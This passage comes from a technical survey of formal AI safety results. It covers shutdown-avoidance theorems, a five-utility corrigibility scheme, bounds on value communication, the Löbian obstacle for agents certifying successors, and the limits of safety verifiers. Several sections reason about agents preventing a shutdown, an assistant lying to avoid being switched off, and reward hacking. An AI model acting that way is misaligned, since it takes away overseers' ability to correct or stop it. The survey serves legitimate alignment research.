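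*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives stronger evidence of a conflict, with three theorems that need neither REWIRE nor an agent that maximises expected utility. Under conditions that seem mild, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers a press will try to cause one. Agents that discriminate between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Patient agents will also accept losses beforehand to prevent or cause a press. Suppose an agent expects a shutdown in ten steps and would otherwise earn 1 per step from then on. Preventing the shutdown is worth about 3.5 to it now if its discount factor is 0.9, and about 90 if its discount factor is 0.99.

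Thornley intends the theorems as a guide for designers, since an agent that leaves the button alone must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. An initial review of the conditions found none that a useful agent could clearly learn to violate and that would clearly help if violated.

### Five utilities in order of priority

Nayebi's proposed solution gives the agent five utilities and weights them so that a more important one always outweighs the less important ones. It uses the off-switch game, in which the agent can act, shut itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to approve it or switch the agent off. The weights below are one choice that meets Nayebi's conditions.

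| Utility | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or shutting itself off | 10 |
| Switch access | 0 if the off-switch is as likely to work as before, down to −1 if that changes | 7 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 6 |
| Caution | 0 if a range of other goals remain as achievable as before, down to −1 if they don't | 5 |
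| Task | −1 to 1 | 1 |

If the assistant acts without approval, it loses 20 points, because its deference score falls from 1 to −1. It could gain at most 19 points in return: 12 for truthfulness, 5 for caution and 2 for the task. If it lies, it loses 12 points and could gain at most 7. If the smallest possible penalty for caution is 0.5, the assistant loses 2.5 points by incurring it and could gain at most 2.

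Nayebi proves that in a single round, the assistant's best policy is to wait, tell the truth and leave the off switch working, whatever the person knows and however poor their judgement is. The proof assumes that the assistant can always find a truthful message that doesn't affect its other goals, which may not be true if the approved task has side effects.

Corrigibility doesn't guarantee a good outcome. If an action is worth −2 to a person and switching the assistant off is worth −1, a person who approves every proposal gets −2 even from a perfectly corrigible assistant. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi also assumes that the person switches the assistant off whenever doing so has the higher expected value, and that switching it off does no harm on average.

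Nayebi presents the five separate utilities as the way around the no-go theorem, which concerns agents with a single reward, but the assistant maximises their weighted sum, which is also a single reward. Nayebi's result is possible because the off-switch game has no action like REWIRE. If the assistant could replace its score with a higher constant, and valued the change as the no-go theorem assumes, it would do so despite the five utilities. In the workshop version of the paper, Nayebi describes the result more narrowly, as a complete formal solution "in the off-switch game".

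### Errors and longer games

A real assistant would have to learn the utilities from data and would not plan perfectly. Nayebi proves that, in a single round, the chance of a violation is at most C × (planning error + 4 × model error). C depends on the margins by which each violation loses more utility than it could gain. In the example, the margins are 1, 5 and 0.5, so C = 1/1 + 1/5 + 1/0.5 = 3.2. If both errors are 0.001, the chance of a violation is at most 1.6%.

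The model error in this theorem is the largest error across all situations. Nayebi's abstract instead refers to mean squared error, which can be small even if the assistant badly misjudges a few rare situations. Developers can estimate the average error by testing, but not the largest one.

Nayebi extends the guarantee to games with many rounds. To meet the condition about successors, Nayebi assumes that every agent the assistant creates has the same five utilities. The extended theorem also requires each margin to be larger than anything the assistant could gain in later rounds, which is possible only for a very impatient agent. The margin for caution is at most that utility's weight, w. The possible later gain is 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, where γ is the discount factor. This sum is more than 4w because three of the other weights are larger than w. So 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less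 than 1, and γ must be below 1/9. Even at 1/9, a reward three rounds away counts for only 1/729 as much as one now. Nayebi gives a limit of up to 1/3, which doesn't account for the three larger weights.

Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards to a smaller range for more patient agents. Clipping reduces the later gains but also the margins, so it can't help once γ reaches ½.

A patient assistant could have a reason to misbehave if a person is about to switch it off and a lie would prevent this. It would lose 12 points now by lying. But if shutdown ends the 10 points it earns per round for deference, then with γ = 0.9 staying on is worth up to 90 points, so the assistant would lie to keep earning them. A designer could keep awarding the points after shutdown, but this would be another compensation scheme like the one Soares and colleagues examined.

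A commenter raised a related problem under Nayebi's forum post *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*. If the first priority always takes precedence, even a minute expected improvement in it outweighs everything else, so an agent that is uncertain about the future may never get to its other priorities. Nayebi replied that the four safety utilities test a single step and that only the task involves long-term planning. The commenter accepted this but thought it would be hard to build an AI that doesn't plan ahead on those four. The example of the lie supports the commenter, because an agent that maximises the discounted sum in Nayebi's theorem does plan ahead to collect safety points.

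Errors also matter more as the game gets longer. A nearly optimal planner loses almost nothing by misbehaving in a late round, because discounting makes that round count for very little. With γ = 0.05, going from one round to ten multiplies the bound on the chance of a violation by about 540 billion. The post says this chance grows linearly, which is true as the errors get larger but not as the number of rounds increases.

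The theorem also bounds a "control meter" that runs from 0, for full human control, to 1, for none. For ten rounds without a violation, the theorem shows only that the meter has at most a 96% chance of exceeding 0.9.

### Agents that someone has modified

A corrigible agent may stop being corrigible if an attacker changes its code. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Like the proof for robots, this one uses an agent that misbehaves only if a program it simulates halts.

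The question becomes decidable if it covers only a fixed number of steps, H. If neither the agent nor its environment involves chance, a verifier can run them for H steps and check for violations. If either does, Nayebi proposes running many simulations, adding noise to the results to protect private data, and passing the agent if the estimated rate of violations is below ¼. Nayebi claims that this efficiently determines whether the chance of a violation within H steps is exactly zero.

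The test shows much less than that, since an agent that misbehaves in 10% of runs would normally pass. No efficient test is likely to do what Nayebi claims. An agent could pick random truth values for the variables of a logical formula and misbehave if they make the formula true. As with circuits, an efficient test for such agents would provide a fast randomised method for SAT.

Simulation can still provide a statistical guarantee. If 3,000 simulations of H steps each produce no violation, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the chance of a violation within H steps is below 0.1%, provided the simulated environment matches the real one. An agent that waits until step H + 1 to misbehave would pass this test. Nayebi recommends repeating the test, which could catch such an agent if each new test starts from the agent's current state and finishes before the agent takes its next H steps.

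### How much communication agreement requires

A corrigible agent lets people correct it, but they still have to tell it what they want. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much communication this takes. The model has three main quantities:

- M is the number of objectives. Each objective gives every possible situation a score from 0 to 1, for example for how harmful an answer would be.
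- N is the number of agents, including both people and AI systems.
- D is the number of possible situations, or task states, for each objective.

Each agent starts with some private information and a prior, which assigns a probability to every state. The agents take turns announcing the score they expect and update their beliefs based on what they hear. They agree when, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε, with a total chance of failure of at most δ.

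Nayebi proves that the agents can always agree after O(MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)) messages, where O means that constant factors are left out. The first term covers the messages needed to reach a common prior. As long as the agents disagree, every round of about N messages lets at least one of them rule out some states. Each agent can do this fewer than D times, so N agents need at most about N²D messages per objective. The second term covers the messages needed to reach agreement from there. The bound is the same if the agents announce only whether their expected score is high, medium or low.

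Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that two agents who start with a common prior need only O(1/(δε²)) messages, regardless of the number of states, D. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, an earlier version of Nayebi (2025), gives a bound of O(D + 1/(ε²δ²)) for two agents without a common prior. If n yes-or-no facts describe a situation, then D = 2^n, so the difference between the two bounds grows exponentially with n. The table sets ε and δ to 0.1 and ignores constant factors.

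| Facts, n | States, D | Messages with a common prior | Messages without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,000 | 11,024 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1,000 | about 1.06 million |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 1,000 | 1.3 × 10^30 |

At a million messages per second, the last case would take about three million times the age of the universe. However, these are upper bounds on the number of messages needed, and a better method might need far fewer.

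### What the lower bounds rule out

Nayebi also proves lower bounds, which show how much communication the hardest cases require. Here ν measures how far apart the agents' priors are.

| Methods covered | Minimum cost, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|
| All methods | MN² log(1/ε) bits |
| Methods that leave the agents' beliefs less than half as far apart as their priors were | MN²(ν + log(1/ε)) bits |
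| Methods that first build a common prior in a specified way, with each bit changing the agents' beliefs by a limited factor | MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| Methods that learn other agents' beliefs by sampling | M × e^D samples |

Only the first bound covers every method. It doesn't contain D, and it grows only in proportion to M. For 1,000 objectives, 100 agents and a tolerance of 0.01, it comes to about 66 million bits, or 8 megabytes. Nayebi concludes from this bound that encoding "all human values" is intractable, but the bound makes agreement intractable only if the number of objectives is astronomically large, for example if every state needs its own objective. The second bound adds little because ν is at most 1 in that theorem.

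The sampling bound comes from a case where the two agents' priors differ by only about e^(−D). Detecting a difference this small takes about e^D samples, or more than 10^43 for 100 states. But objectives are scored between 0 and 1, so the difference can hardly affect the expected scores before the agents receive private information. It matters if the rare state is a disaster that the average score does not reflect.

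The result shows that sampling will miss some rare states. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is inevitable in large state spaces, but an AI system might never reach the missed states or exploit them. Nayebi's advice to concentrate oversight on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous doesn't depend on that conclusion.

For agents with limited computing power, Nayebi calculates that one method of reaching agreement could take a number of steps about 19 trillion digits long, even with only two agents, a common prior and one objective. This too is an upper bound, so it doesn't show that agreement must take that many steps.

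Nayebi argues that communication will be at least as hard in practice as in the model, which assumes that every agent is honest and perfectly rational. This argument is reasonable if the aim is for people and AI systems to expect the same scores. But an AI system can follow a person's instructions without sharing their expectations, and two agents can agree and both be wrong.

### Does pretraining already supply the agreement?

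Another commenter on the forum post suggested that a language model may learn most of what it needs to know about human values from its pretraining data, the text on which developers first train it. People would then only have to point the model to the right part of what it has learned. Nayebi replied that constructing such a pointer already requires the model to distinguish between all the possible values, so the lower bound applies wherever the communication happens. The commenter answered that pretraining on 30 trillion tokens provides about 10^15 bits, and that some bits are much easier to obtain than others.

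Both points are correct. Pretraining doesn't reduce the total number of bits needed, but it can greatly reduce how many of them people have to supply through feedback. The 10^15 bits are about 15 million times the 66 million in the example with 1,000 objectives, but far too few for an objective that needs separate information about each of 2^100 states. Pretraining text is evidence about what people say and do, and, as with Dana and the chocolate, a model needs further assumptions to infer what they want.

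Nayebi recommends aiming for a small set of values, such as the five utilities for corrigibility. This keeps M small but does not reduce D, since an assistant still has to recognise a lie or a broken switch in every situation it might meet. The first commenter therefore thought the natural next question was how to make D small in practice. One way is to use regularities in the world. If 100 yes-or-no facts are independent, an agent's prior consists of 100 probabilities, and two agents can compare those without considering 2^100 states one by one.

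## Systems that certify themselves or their successors

Nayebi's guarantee for corrigible agents assumes that every agent the assistant creates has the same five utilities. An assistant that tried to prove this about a successor or its own next version would face two theorems that limit what a proof system can prove about itself.

### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

A formal theory is a set of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check every proof. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic (PA), a theory of the whole numbers. Proofs are text, and a program can encode text as numbers, so some sentences of arithmetic are in effect about PA's own proofs. Logicians write □A for the sentence "PA proves A" and ⊥ for a contradiction, such as "0 does not equal 0". They write "PA is consistent" as ¬□⊥, where ¬ means "not".

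Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency, ¬□⊥. The same is true of any consistent theory that includes PA and has axioms a computer can recognise. Gödel constructed a sentence G that is true exactly when PA does not prove it, and PA proves this equivalence, G ↔ ¬□G. If PA proved G, it would prove both □G, because a computer can check the proof, and ¬□G, because that follows from G. A consistent PA therefore doesn't prove G. This argument is simple enough to carry out within PA, so PA proves ¬□⊥ → ¬□G. If PA also proved ¬□⊥, it would prove ¬□G and hence G, which a consistent PA cannot do.

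Even if a theory proved its own consistency, the proof would not be a reason to trust it. As *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out, an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, is more general: if PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A. PA can therefore prove "if PA proves A, then A is true" only when it already proves A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, this holds even though everything PA proves about the whole numbers is in fact true. The proof uses three facts:

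- If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
- PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- PA proves □A → □□A.

It resembles a joke proof that Santa Claus exists. Let S be the sentence "If S is true, Santa Claus exists." Suppose S is true. Then Santa Claus exists, by what S states. This shows that if S is true, Santa Claus exists, which is S itself. So S is true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable", which arithmetic can express:

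1. Choose a sentence S for which PA proves S ↔ (□S → A).
2. By the first two facts, PA proves □S → (□□S → □A).
3. By the third fact, PA proves □S → □□S, so it proves □S → □A.
4. PA proves □A → A by assumption, so it proves □S → A.
5. This is equivalent to S, so PA proves S, and therefore □S.
6. From steps 4 and 5, PA proves A.

Gödel's second theorem is the case where A is ⊥, because ¬□⊥ means the same as □⊥ → ⊥.

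### The Löbian obstacle

Traditional models of rational action place the agent outside its environment, so it never has to reason about itself (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019, *Embedded Agency*). An agent that can build or modify agents must do this reasoning. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, and found that Löb's theorem is an obstacle to this approval.

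Suppose an agent runs programs that people submit, but only if it has a proof in PA that the program never outputs the password X. It wants to hand over to a successor that follows the same rule. The successor is also a program, so the agent first has to prove that the successor never outputs X. The successor would output X only if it ran a program p that outputs X despite a proof in PA that p never does. The agent therefore needs to prove in PA, for every program p,

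□(p never outputs X) → p never outputs X.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if PA proves this program safe, then it is safe" only for programs that PA already proves safe. Someone could submit a program that prints X immediately. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove that this program is safe, so it cannot prove the implication for it, and the agent cannot approve the successor. The agent could instead check every program the successor will ever run, but then it would not need a successor that makes its own decisions.

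Here the agent cannot approve even an exact copy of itself, which is a different problem from the possibility that a safe change cannot be proved safe.

### A chain of three agents

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let PA₁ be PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent", and let PA₂ be PA₁ plus the axiom "PA₁ is consistent".

| Agent | Theory it uses for proofs | Successors it can approve |
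|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | PA₂ | Agents that use PA₁ or PA |
| Agent 2 | PA₁ | Agents that use PA |
| Agent 3 | PA | Only agents that use something weaker than PA |

Agent 2 can approve Agent 3 because PA₁ includes the axiom that PA is consistent. Agent 3 outputs X only if it runs a program that outputs X even though PA proves that the program never does. But if the program outputs X, PA also proves that it does, because a record of the program's steps can be turned into a proof. PA would then be inconsistent, which the axiom rules out. Agent 1 approves Agent 2 by the same reasoning, using the axiom that PA₁ is consistent. Agent 3 has no such axiom about PA, so it cannot approve a copy of itself.

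The Löbian obstacle concerns successors whose theory is as strong as the agent's own. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as forbidding full certification of a successor, which is too broad, because Agent 1 in the chain fully certifies Agent 2. For goals more complicated than never outputting X, consistency may not be enough, and each theory then needs axioms stating that whatever the next theory proves is true.

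The main drawback is that the chain ends. A designer who wants a thousand generations can start with PA₁₀₀₀, and this takes little extra trust, because anyone who accepts PA's axioms as true should accept each added axiom too. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* builds a similar sequence of theories from set theory and continues it beyond every finite level by combining all the theories so far. An agent that starts with the combined theory can choose any finite number of further generations when it builds its successor, but the number is then fixed, so the chain still ends.

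### Probabilities instead of proofs

Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove, not the probability an agent can assign to a sentence. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the obstacle therefore doesn't apply to agents who reason probabilistically. Such an agent could be 99.99% confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent and approve a copy of itself on that basis. If this is its only doubt, the risk doesn't grow with each generation, because every copy is safe if Peano arithmetic is consistent. The risk does grow if each generation can introduce new errors. For example, if each has an independent 0.1% chance of producing a bad successor, the chance of at least one in a thousand generations is about 63%.

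The agent's beliefs about its own beliefs also have to make sense. In 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a condition for this called probabilistic reflection. If the agent gives a sentence a probability strictly between *a* and *b*, it must be certain that this probability is strictly between *a* and *b*. Consider the sentence L, "The agent gives L a probability below ½."

- If L's probability were below ½, the agent would be certain of that, and so certain of L. The probability would be 1.
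- If it were above ½, the agent would be certain that L is false. The probability would be 0.

L's probability must therefore be exactly ½. The agent can be certain that this probability is between 0.499 and 0.501, but cannot be certain whether it is below ½. Christiano and colleagues proved that probabilities can be assigned to all sentences at once in a way that meets the condition. But the agent knows its own probabilities only approximately, and no algorithm can compute them.

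Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical sentences and improves them over time. It treats each probability as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Each day it sets prices so that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. The price of every provable sentence approaches $1. As n grows, the day-n price of "Peano arithmetic (PA) has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols" also approaches $1, even though PA never proves its own consistency.

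These guarantees hold only in the limit and give no date by which a particular belief is reliable, so an agent could still be badly wrong when it approves a successor. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Demski and colleagues sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time, which is closer to what a designer needs than accurate beliefs alone.

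### A risk budget for repeated changes

An agent that accepts changes forever must make errors less and less often to keep its total risk limited. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies gates that accept or reject each proposed change. Here δₙ is the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe change at step n, and TPRₙ is the chance that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens requires the sum of the δₙ to be finite, so that risk is limited, and the sum of the TPRₙ to be infinite, so that improvement never stops.

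If the gate is a classifier, and safe and unsafe changes overlap in the features it examines, then TPRₙ is at most C × δₙ^β, for constants C and β with β below 1. A stricter gate therefore also rejects more safe changes. If δₙ shrinks like 1/n², for example, the expected number of accepted improvements is finite. This theorem does not apply to some schedules in which δₙ shrinks more slowly, but a separate limit applies to any finite number of steps. If the δₙ must total at most 1 over a million steps, the best classifier in Scrivens's example accepts about 87 improvements.

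That example assumes that safe and unsafe changes are one standard deviation apart on average. Scrivens reports separations of only 0.059 to 0.091 in three real systems. With those values, the same formula gives fewer than two improvements.

A sound verifier avoids the trade-off because its δₙ is always zero. Scrivens's example starts from a system that is safe by a margin m. If changing the system's parameters by a distance d can change its behaviour by at most L × d, every change smaller than m/L is safe. On the language model GPT-2, with 147,456 adjustable parameters, this method accepted 35% of safe changes. That guarantee depended on an estimate of L, and Scrivens has an unconditional guarantee only for up to 17,408 parameters. The method covers only small changes around one verified system, so to go further the verifier has to establish a new margin from a new starting point.

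### Gumbau Mezquita on self-modification

Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can certify that a self-modifying system will remain safe. The paper represents self-modification as a computable map Φ from each program to its modified version. Programs that behave the same must still behave the same after modification. Φ *preserves* a property for a program if the program has the property both before and after modification, or at neither time.

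Suppose that Φ makes some program lose the property, and that the program that never answers lacks the property both before and after Φ is applied. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can then decide, for every program, whether Φ preserves the property. Rice's theorem applies because whether Φ preserves the property depends only on the program's behaviour, and Φ preserves it for some programs but not others.

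The paper concludes from this that even if a system is known to be safe now, no algorithm can decide whether it will be safe after its next modification. The paper's own example shows that this doesn't follow. The property there is "answers every input", and the modification Φ deletes every answer except the one to input 0. Any system that has the property loses it, so if a system is known to have the property now, we also know that it won't have it after the modification. The general question is undecidable only because no algorithm can tell which systems have the property before the modification.

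The conclusion does hold for some other modifications. Suppose a system replies to every input with the text of a Turing machine M, and Φ turns it into a system that simulates M until it halts and only then replies. The original system answers every input, but the modified one does so only if M halts.

Gumbau Mezquita also claims that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and that such a system is "narrow" rather than general. The filter that removes X is also a counterexample to this claim, if the system can rewrite everything except the filter. The system's behaviour can then change forever without any version outputting X. The theorem doesn't apply because these modifications never make the system lose the property. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting modifications can avoid the theorem, but only by limiting self-improvement to some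 extent. The limitation is small here, because the filtered system is still fully general.

### Accepting only changes that carry a proof

A more flexible design keeps a proof checker fixed and lets the system replace everything else. The checker installs a new version only if that version comes with a proof in PA that it never outputs X. If PA is consistent, no installed version outputs X, however often the behaviour changes. PA cannot prove that the whole design never outputs X, but developers can accept this if they are confident that PA is consistent.

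The Löbian obstacle returns if the system has to prove a replacement checker safe from scratch. It can avoid this by proving only that the new checker accepts no proof that the old one would reject, which doesn't require proving that PA is consistent. This method lets the system make its checker faster or stricter, but never add an axiom.

Such a design rejects some good changes. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate can accept every improvement and nothing else. The proof resembles the one about sound controllers and uses a program that performs well only if the gate rejects it. A search program that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals fails too, because the list can contain a proposal that is good exactly when the program doesn't choose it. Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help either.

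Moser and colleagues also show that a gate that requires proof of improvement misses infinitely many improvements. In their model, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. The missed improvements are those where the current program runs forever but the theory can't prove that it does. If the theory can prove that the current program scores 0, a record of the new program outputting 1 is enough to prove any real improvement. Safety properties such as "never outputs X" are harder to confirm.

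A time limit makes it possible to identify every improvement in a test score, but the score can then diverge from the real goal. In an example adapted from Moser and colleagues, a system can solve ten tasks, but all too slowly for the test, so it scores 0. Each update lets it solve one task fast enough but leaves it unable to solve another. After five updates, it scores 5 but can solve only five tasks. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

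### Who verifies the verifier?

A proof checker can contain mistakes, and so can any program or person that checks the checker. Yampolskiy calls this an infinite regress of verifiers and concludes that complete certainty is impossible. A verifier that checks itself doesn't end the regress, because an error could make it wrongly confirm its own correctness. Yampolskiy also argues that AI is unverifiable because an AI can serve as a verifier, and verifiers are unverifiable. But the regress applies equally to a proof that a sorting algorithm works, so while it shows that every guarantee depends on assumptions, it doesn't show that guarantees about AI are especially weak.

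Those assumptions can still be more or less reliable. Yampolskiy cites estimates of 2 to 50 bugs per thousand lines of code, which is a good reason to keep a checker short enough for people to read in full. Yampolskiy also accepts that further checking can increase assurance. If three checkers each miss 1% of errors independently, together they miss one error in a million. In practice, they may miss the same errors for a shared reason, such as a mistake in the specification.

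Gumbau Mezquita presents a stronger version of the regress, in which a second AI supervises the first, a third supervises the second, and so on. He assumes that a supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises and must also modify itself. Every supervisor is then as hard to certify as the original system, so the last one in the chain is always uncertified.

Neither assumption is necessary. The filter that removes X is much simpler than the system it supervises, and it never changes. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a weaker supervisor must have a blind spot because it can examine a system's behaviour on only finitely many inputs. That limit applies to a supervisor with black-box access, but one that reads code or checks a proof can establish a fact about infinitely many inputs in finite time.

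A supervisor can also have the system it supervises find the proofs, because checking a proof can take far less computation than finding one. A simple program can check a proof by confirming that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines, but finding the proof may take great ingenuity or an enormous search. No computable function of a provable sentence's length bounds the length of its shortest proof. If one did, a program could decide which sentences PA proves by trying every proof up to that length, which would solve the halting problem. Some short safety claims may therefore have only proofs that are too long to check, even though each line is easy to check.

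## Guarantees that remain available

A developer without a perfect verifier may still get a useful guarantee from an imperfect one. Agarwal argues that when a property has to hold over an unlimited range of inputs, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast at once, but that some verifier can meet any two of these demands. "Fast" here means that the verifier's running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the system.

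### Sound, complete and fast

Agarwal's main example is the classifier described earlier. It outputs 1 for inputs above its parameter θ and 0 for the rest, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Suppose a verifier can only query the classifier and chooses n inputs in advance.

1. The n inputs divide the range from 0 to 1 into n + 1 intervals, so at least one interval has a width of 1/(n + 1) or more.
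2. Any two classifiers whose parameters lie inside that interval give the same answer to every query.
3. Suppose the specification sets the limit on θ at the middle of the interval, instead of at 0.05. Classifiers in the left half are then aligned and those in the right half are not.
4. A sound verifier cannot certify the right half, so it cannot certify the left half either. It wrongly rejects aligned classifiers over a range of at least 1/(2(n + 1)).

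With nine queries at 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, the first interval runs from 0 to 0.1 and its midpoint is 0.05. The verifier then rejects every aligned classifier. With 99 queries, the bound falls to 0.005.

This bound depends on someone choosing the limit after the verifier has chosen its queries. A real verifier knows the specification, so it can query the input 0.05. The classifier outputs 1 there only if θ is below 0.05, so this single query confirms that a classifier is aligned in every aligned case except when θ is exactly 0.05. No finite number of queries can distinguish that classifier from all those with slightly larger θ. But if θ can only be a multiple of 0.01, one query at 0.055 always shows whether the classifier is aligned.

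The table gives a procedure for each pair of demands. The first and last are Agarwal's.

| Demands met | Procedure | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Query every fraction between 0 and 1 | May never finish |
| Sound and fast | Query 0.05 and certify if the output is 1 | Rejects θ = 0.05 |
| Complete and fast | Certify every classifier | Certifies θ = 0.99 |

The argument from limited evidence doesn't apply to a verifier with white-box access, because it can read θ. For such a verifier, the three demands conflict only because of limits on computation. No fast verifier is sound and complete for all ReLU networks unless P = NP, and no verifier of any speed is sound and complete for systems that can carry out any computation.

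Agarwal claims that the two obstacles are independent, so the lack of evidence would remain even if P = NP. That is true of a verifier limited to queries. But if P = NP, a verifier that reads the weights could quickly and exactly check a ReLU network over any bounded range of inputs.

### Accepting rare mistakes

A developer who can tolerate a small chance of error can come close to meeting all three demands without reading θ. Suppose a tester runs the classifier on 10,000 random inputs and certifies it if at most 5% of the outputs are 0. By Hoeffding's inequality, a classifier with θ of 0.064 or more has at most a 2% chance of passing, and one with θ of 0.036 or less has at most a 2% chance of failing. The test is unreliable only for classifiers with θ between those values.

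*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) recommended this approach because formal verification could not handle large networks. The aim is to prove a limit on the chance that a system fails on a random input from real use. Such a limit has the same weaknesses as the random tests described earlier.

Agarwal also counts the scores that developers use to train and evaluate language models as complete and fast. These scores are complete only in the sense that every model with a high enough score passes. A safe model can still get a low score, so a test based on scores may be neither sound nor complete.

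### Slow verifiers and cautious ones

A developer who cannot accept even rare mistakes can use an exact solver such as Reluplex or Marabou. These solvers work through a ReLU network's patterns of on and off units, which can take exponential time but always gives the right answer eventually.

A conservative verifier finishes quickly but sometimes fails to certify a safe system. Interval bound propagation, for example, calculates limits for each unit as α,β-CROWN does, but more simply and without splitting the problem. Suppose a network takes an input x between 0 and 1, computes two units that both equal x, and outputs 0.6 plus the first unit minus the second. The output is always 0.6. But the method tracks only that each unit is between 0 and 1, so its lower bound on the output is 0.6 + 0 − 1 = −0.4, and it cannot certify that the output is always at least 0.5.

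The verifier can recover the lost precision by dividing the range of x into ten equal pieces and checking each one separately. The two units can then differ by at most 0.1 in each piece, which proves that the output is at least 0.5. With d inputs, dividing each range this way produces 10^d pieces.

Agarwal tested interval bound propagation on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, trained to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. The method certified this bound on a smaller square covering 49% of that region, but not on one covering 64%. For the whole region, it proved only that the output was at least 0.0002.

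The theorem about queries doesn't apply to interval bound propagation, which reads the network's weights, although Agarwal presents this result as the gap that the theorem predicts. Each of the 32 hidden units switches on or off along a straight line in the input plane. These lines divide the plane into at most 529 regions, which an exact solver could check easily. The network was only 95% accurate in Agarwal's test, so it may break the rule somewhere, in which case the method was right not to certify it.

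A partial certificate can still be useful. A developer could certify Agarwal's network on the smaller square and add a program that sends any input outside that square to a simpler fallback system. Limits on running time help in a similar way, as in the step counters that Melo and colleagues propose and Nayebi's tests of corrigibility over a fixed number of steps.

### Answers that come with proofs

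A developer can require proof of each answer instead of certifying a whole model. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2025), Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues propose training a model to prove to a checking program that its answers are correct.

Suppose a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18, and gives the equation 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. A checker confirms that 18 divides both numbers and that the equation is correct. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide the left side of the equation, and therefore 18. So no common divisor is larger than 18.

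The checker needs no information about the model, because it rejects a wrong answer however the model produced it. More generally, the model and the checker can exchange several messages, and the checker may have a tiny chance of accepting a wrong answer. The model may find a correct answer but fail to prove it, in which case the user gets no answer. Like the judge that Melo and colleagues propose, the method works only where a program can recognise a correct answer.

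A related method works for systems that act continuously, such as a controller for a power grid. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) describes neural certificates, in which a neural network learns a function that proves a controller safe. The function assigns a number to each state of the system. If every unsafe state has a value above 10, the system starts below 10, and the controller never lets the value rise, then the system never reaches an unsafe state. Finding such a function may be difficult, but a verifier only has to check that it meets these conditions.

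### The guaranteed safe AI programme

Proofs about a power grid require a description of the grid as well as of the controller. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed building safety guarantees from three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
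- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

A rule about consequences, such as "never injures anyone", requires a world model, while a rule about outputs, such as "never outputs X", does not. The approach does not depend on how developers made the AI or whether anyone understands its internal workings.

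Suppose an AI drives a car along a straight track at 10 metres per second, and the brakes can stop the car within 10 metres. Once a second, a monitor checks that the track is clear for at least 20 metres, which allows for one more second of driving and then braking. If the track isn't clear that far, a simple backup controller stops the car. The car never hits a stationary obstacle, however badly the AI drives, as long as the AI can't change the speed or override the backup. Each check ensures that the car can still stop at the next one, so a proof about one second of driving covers the whole journey.

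This guarantee depends on the accuracy of its world model. On ice, for example, the car might need 30 metres to stop. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the strength of a guarantee should reflect such uncertainty. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps will actually meet it with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.001, this bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. One response is to certify a system for a short period and shut it down unless the verifier renews the certificate.

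Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody can inspect to a model that provably follows from the laws of physics. The level above that, at the top of the scale, needs no world model because the specification holds in every possible world, as with the filter that removes X. Specifications range from the opinions of human judges to a complete description of everything people want. Verifiers range from informal testing to a proof short enough for a person to read.

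The eight proposed applications differ greatly in difficulty. One is an AI that translates programs from C into Rust. The specification requires that the Rust program do the same thing as the original and contain no security flaws of certain listed types. The world model only has to cover which inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. Another is an AI that proposes ways to stabilise the climate, which requires a model of how the climate responds to each intervention.

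### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

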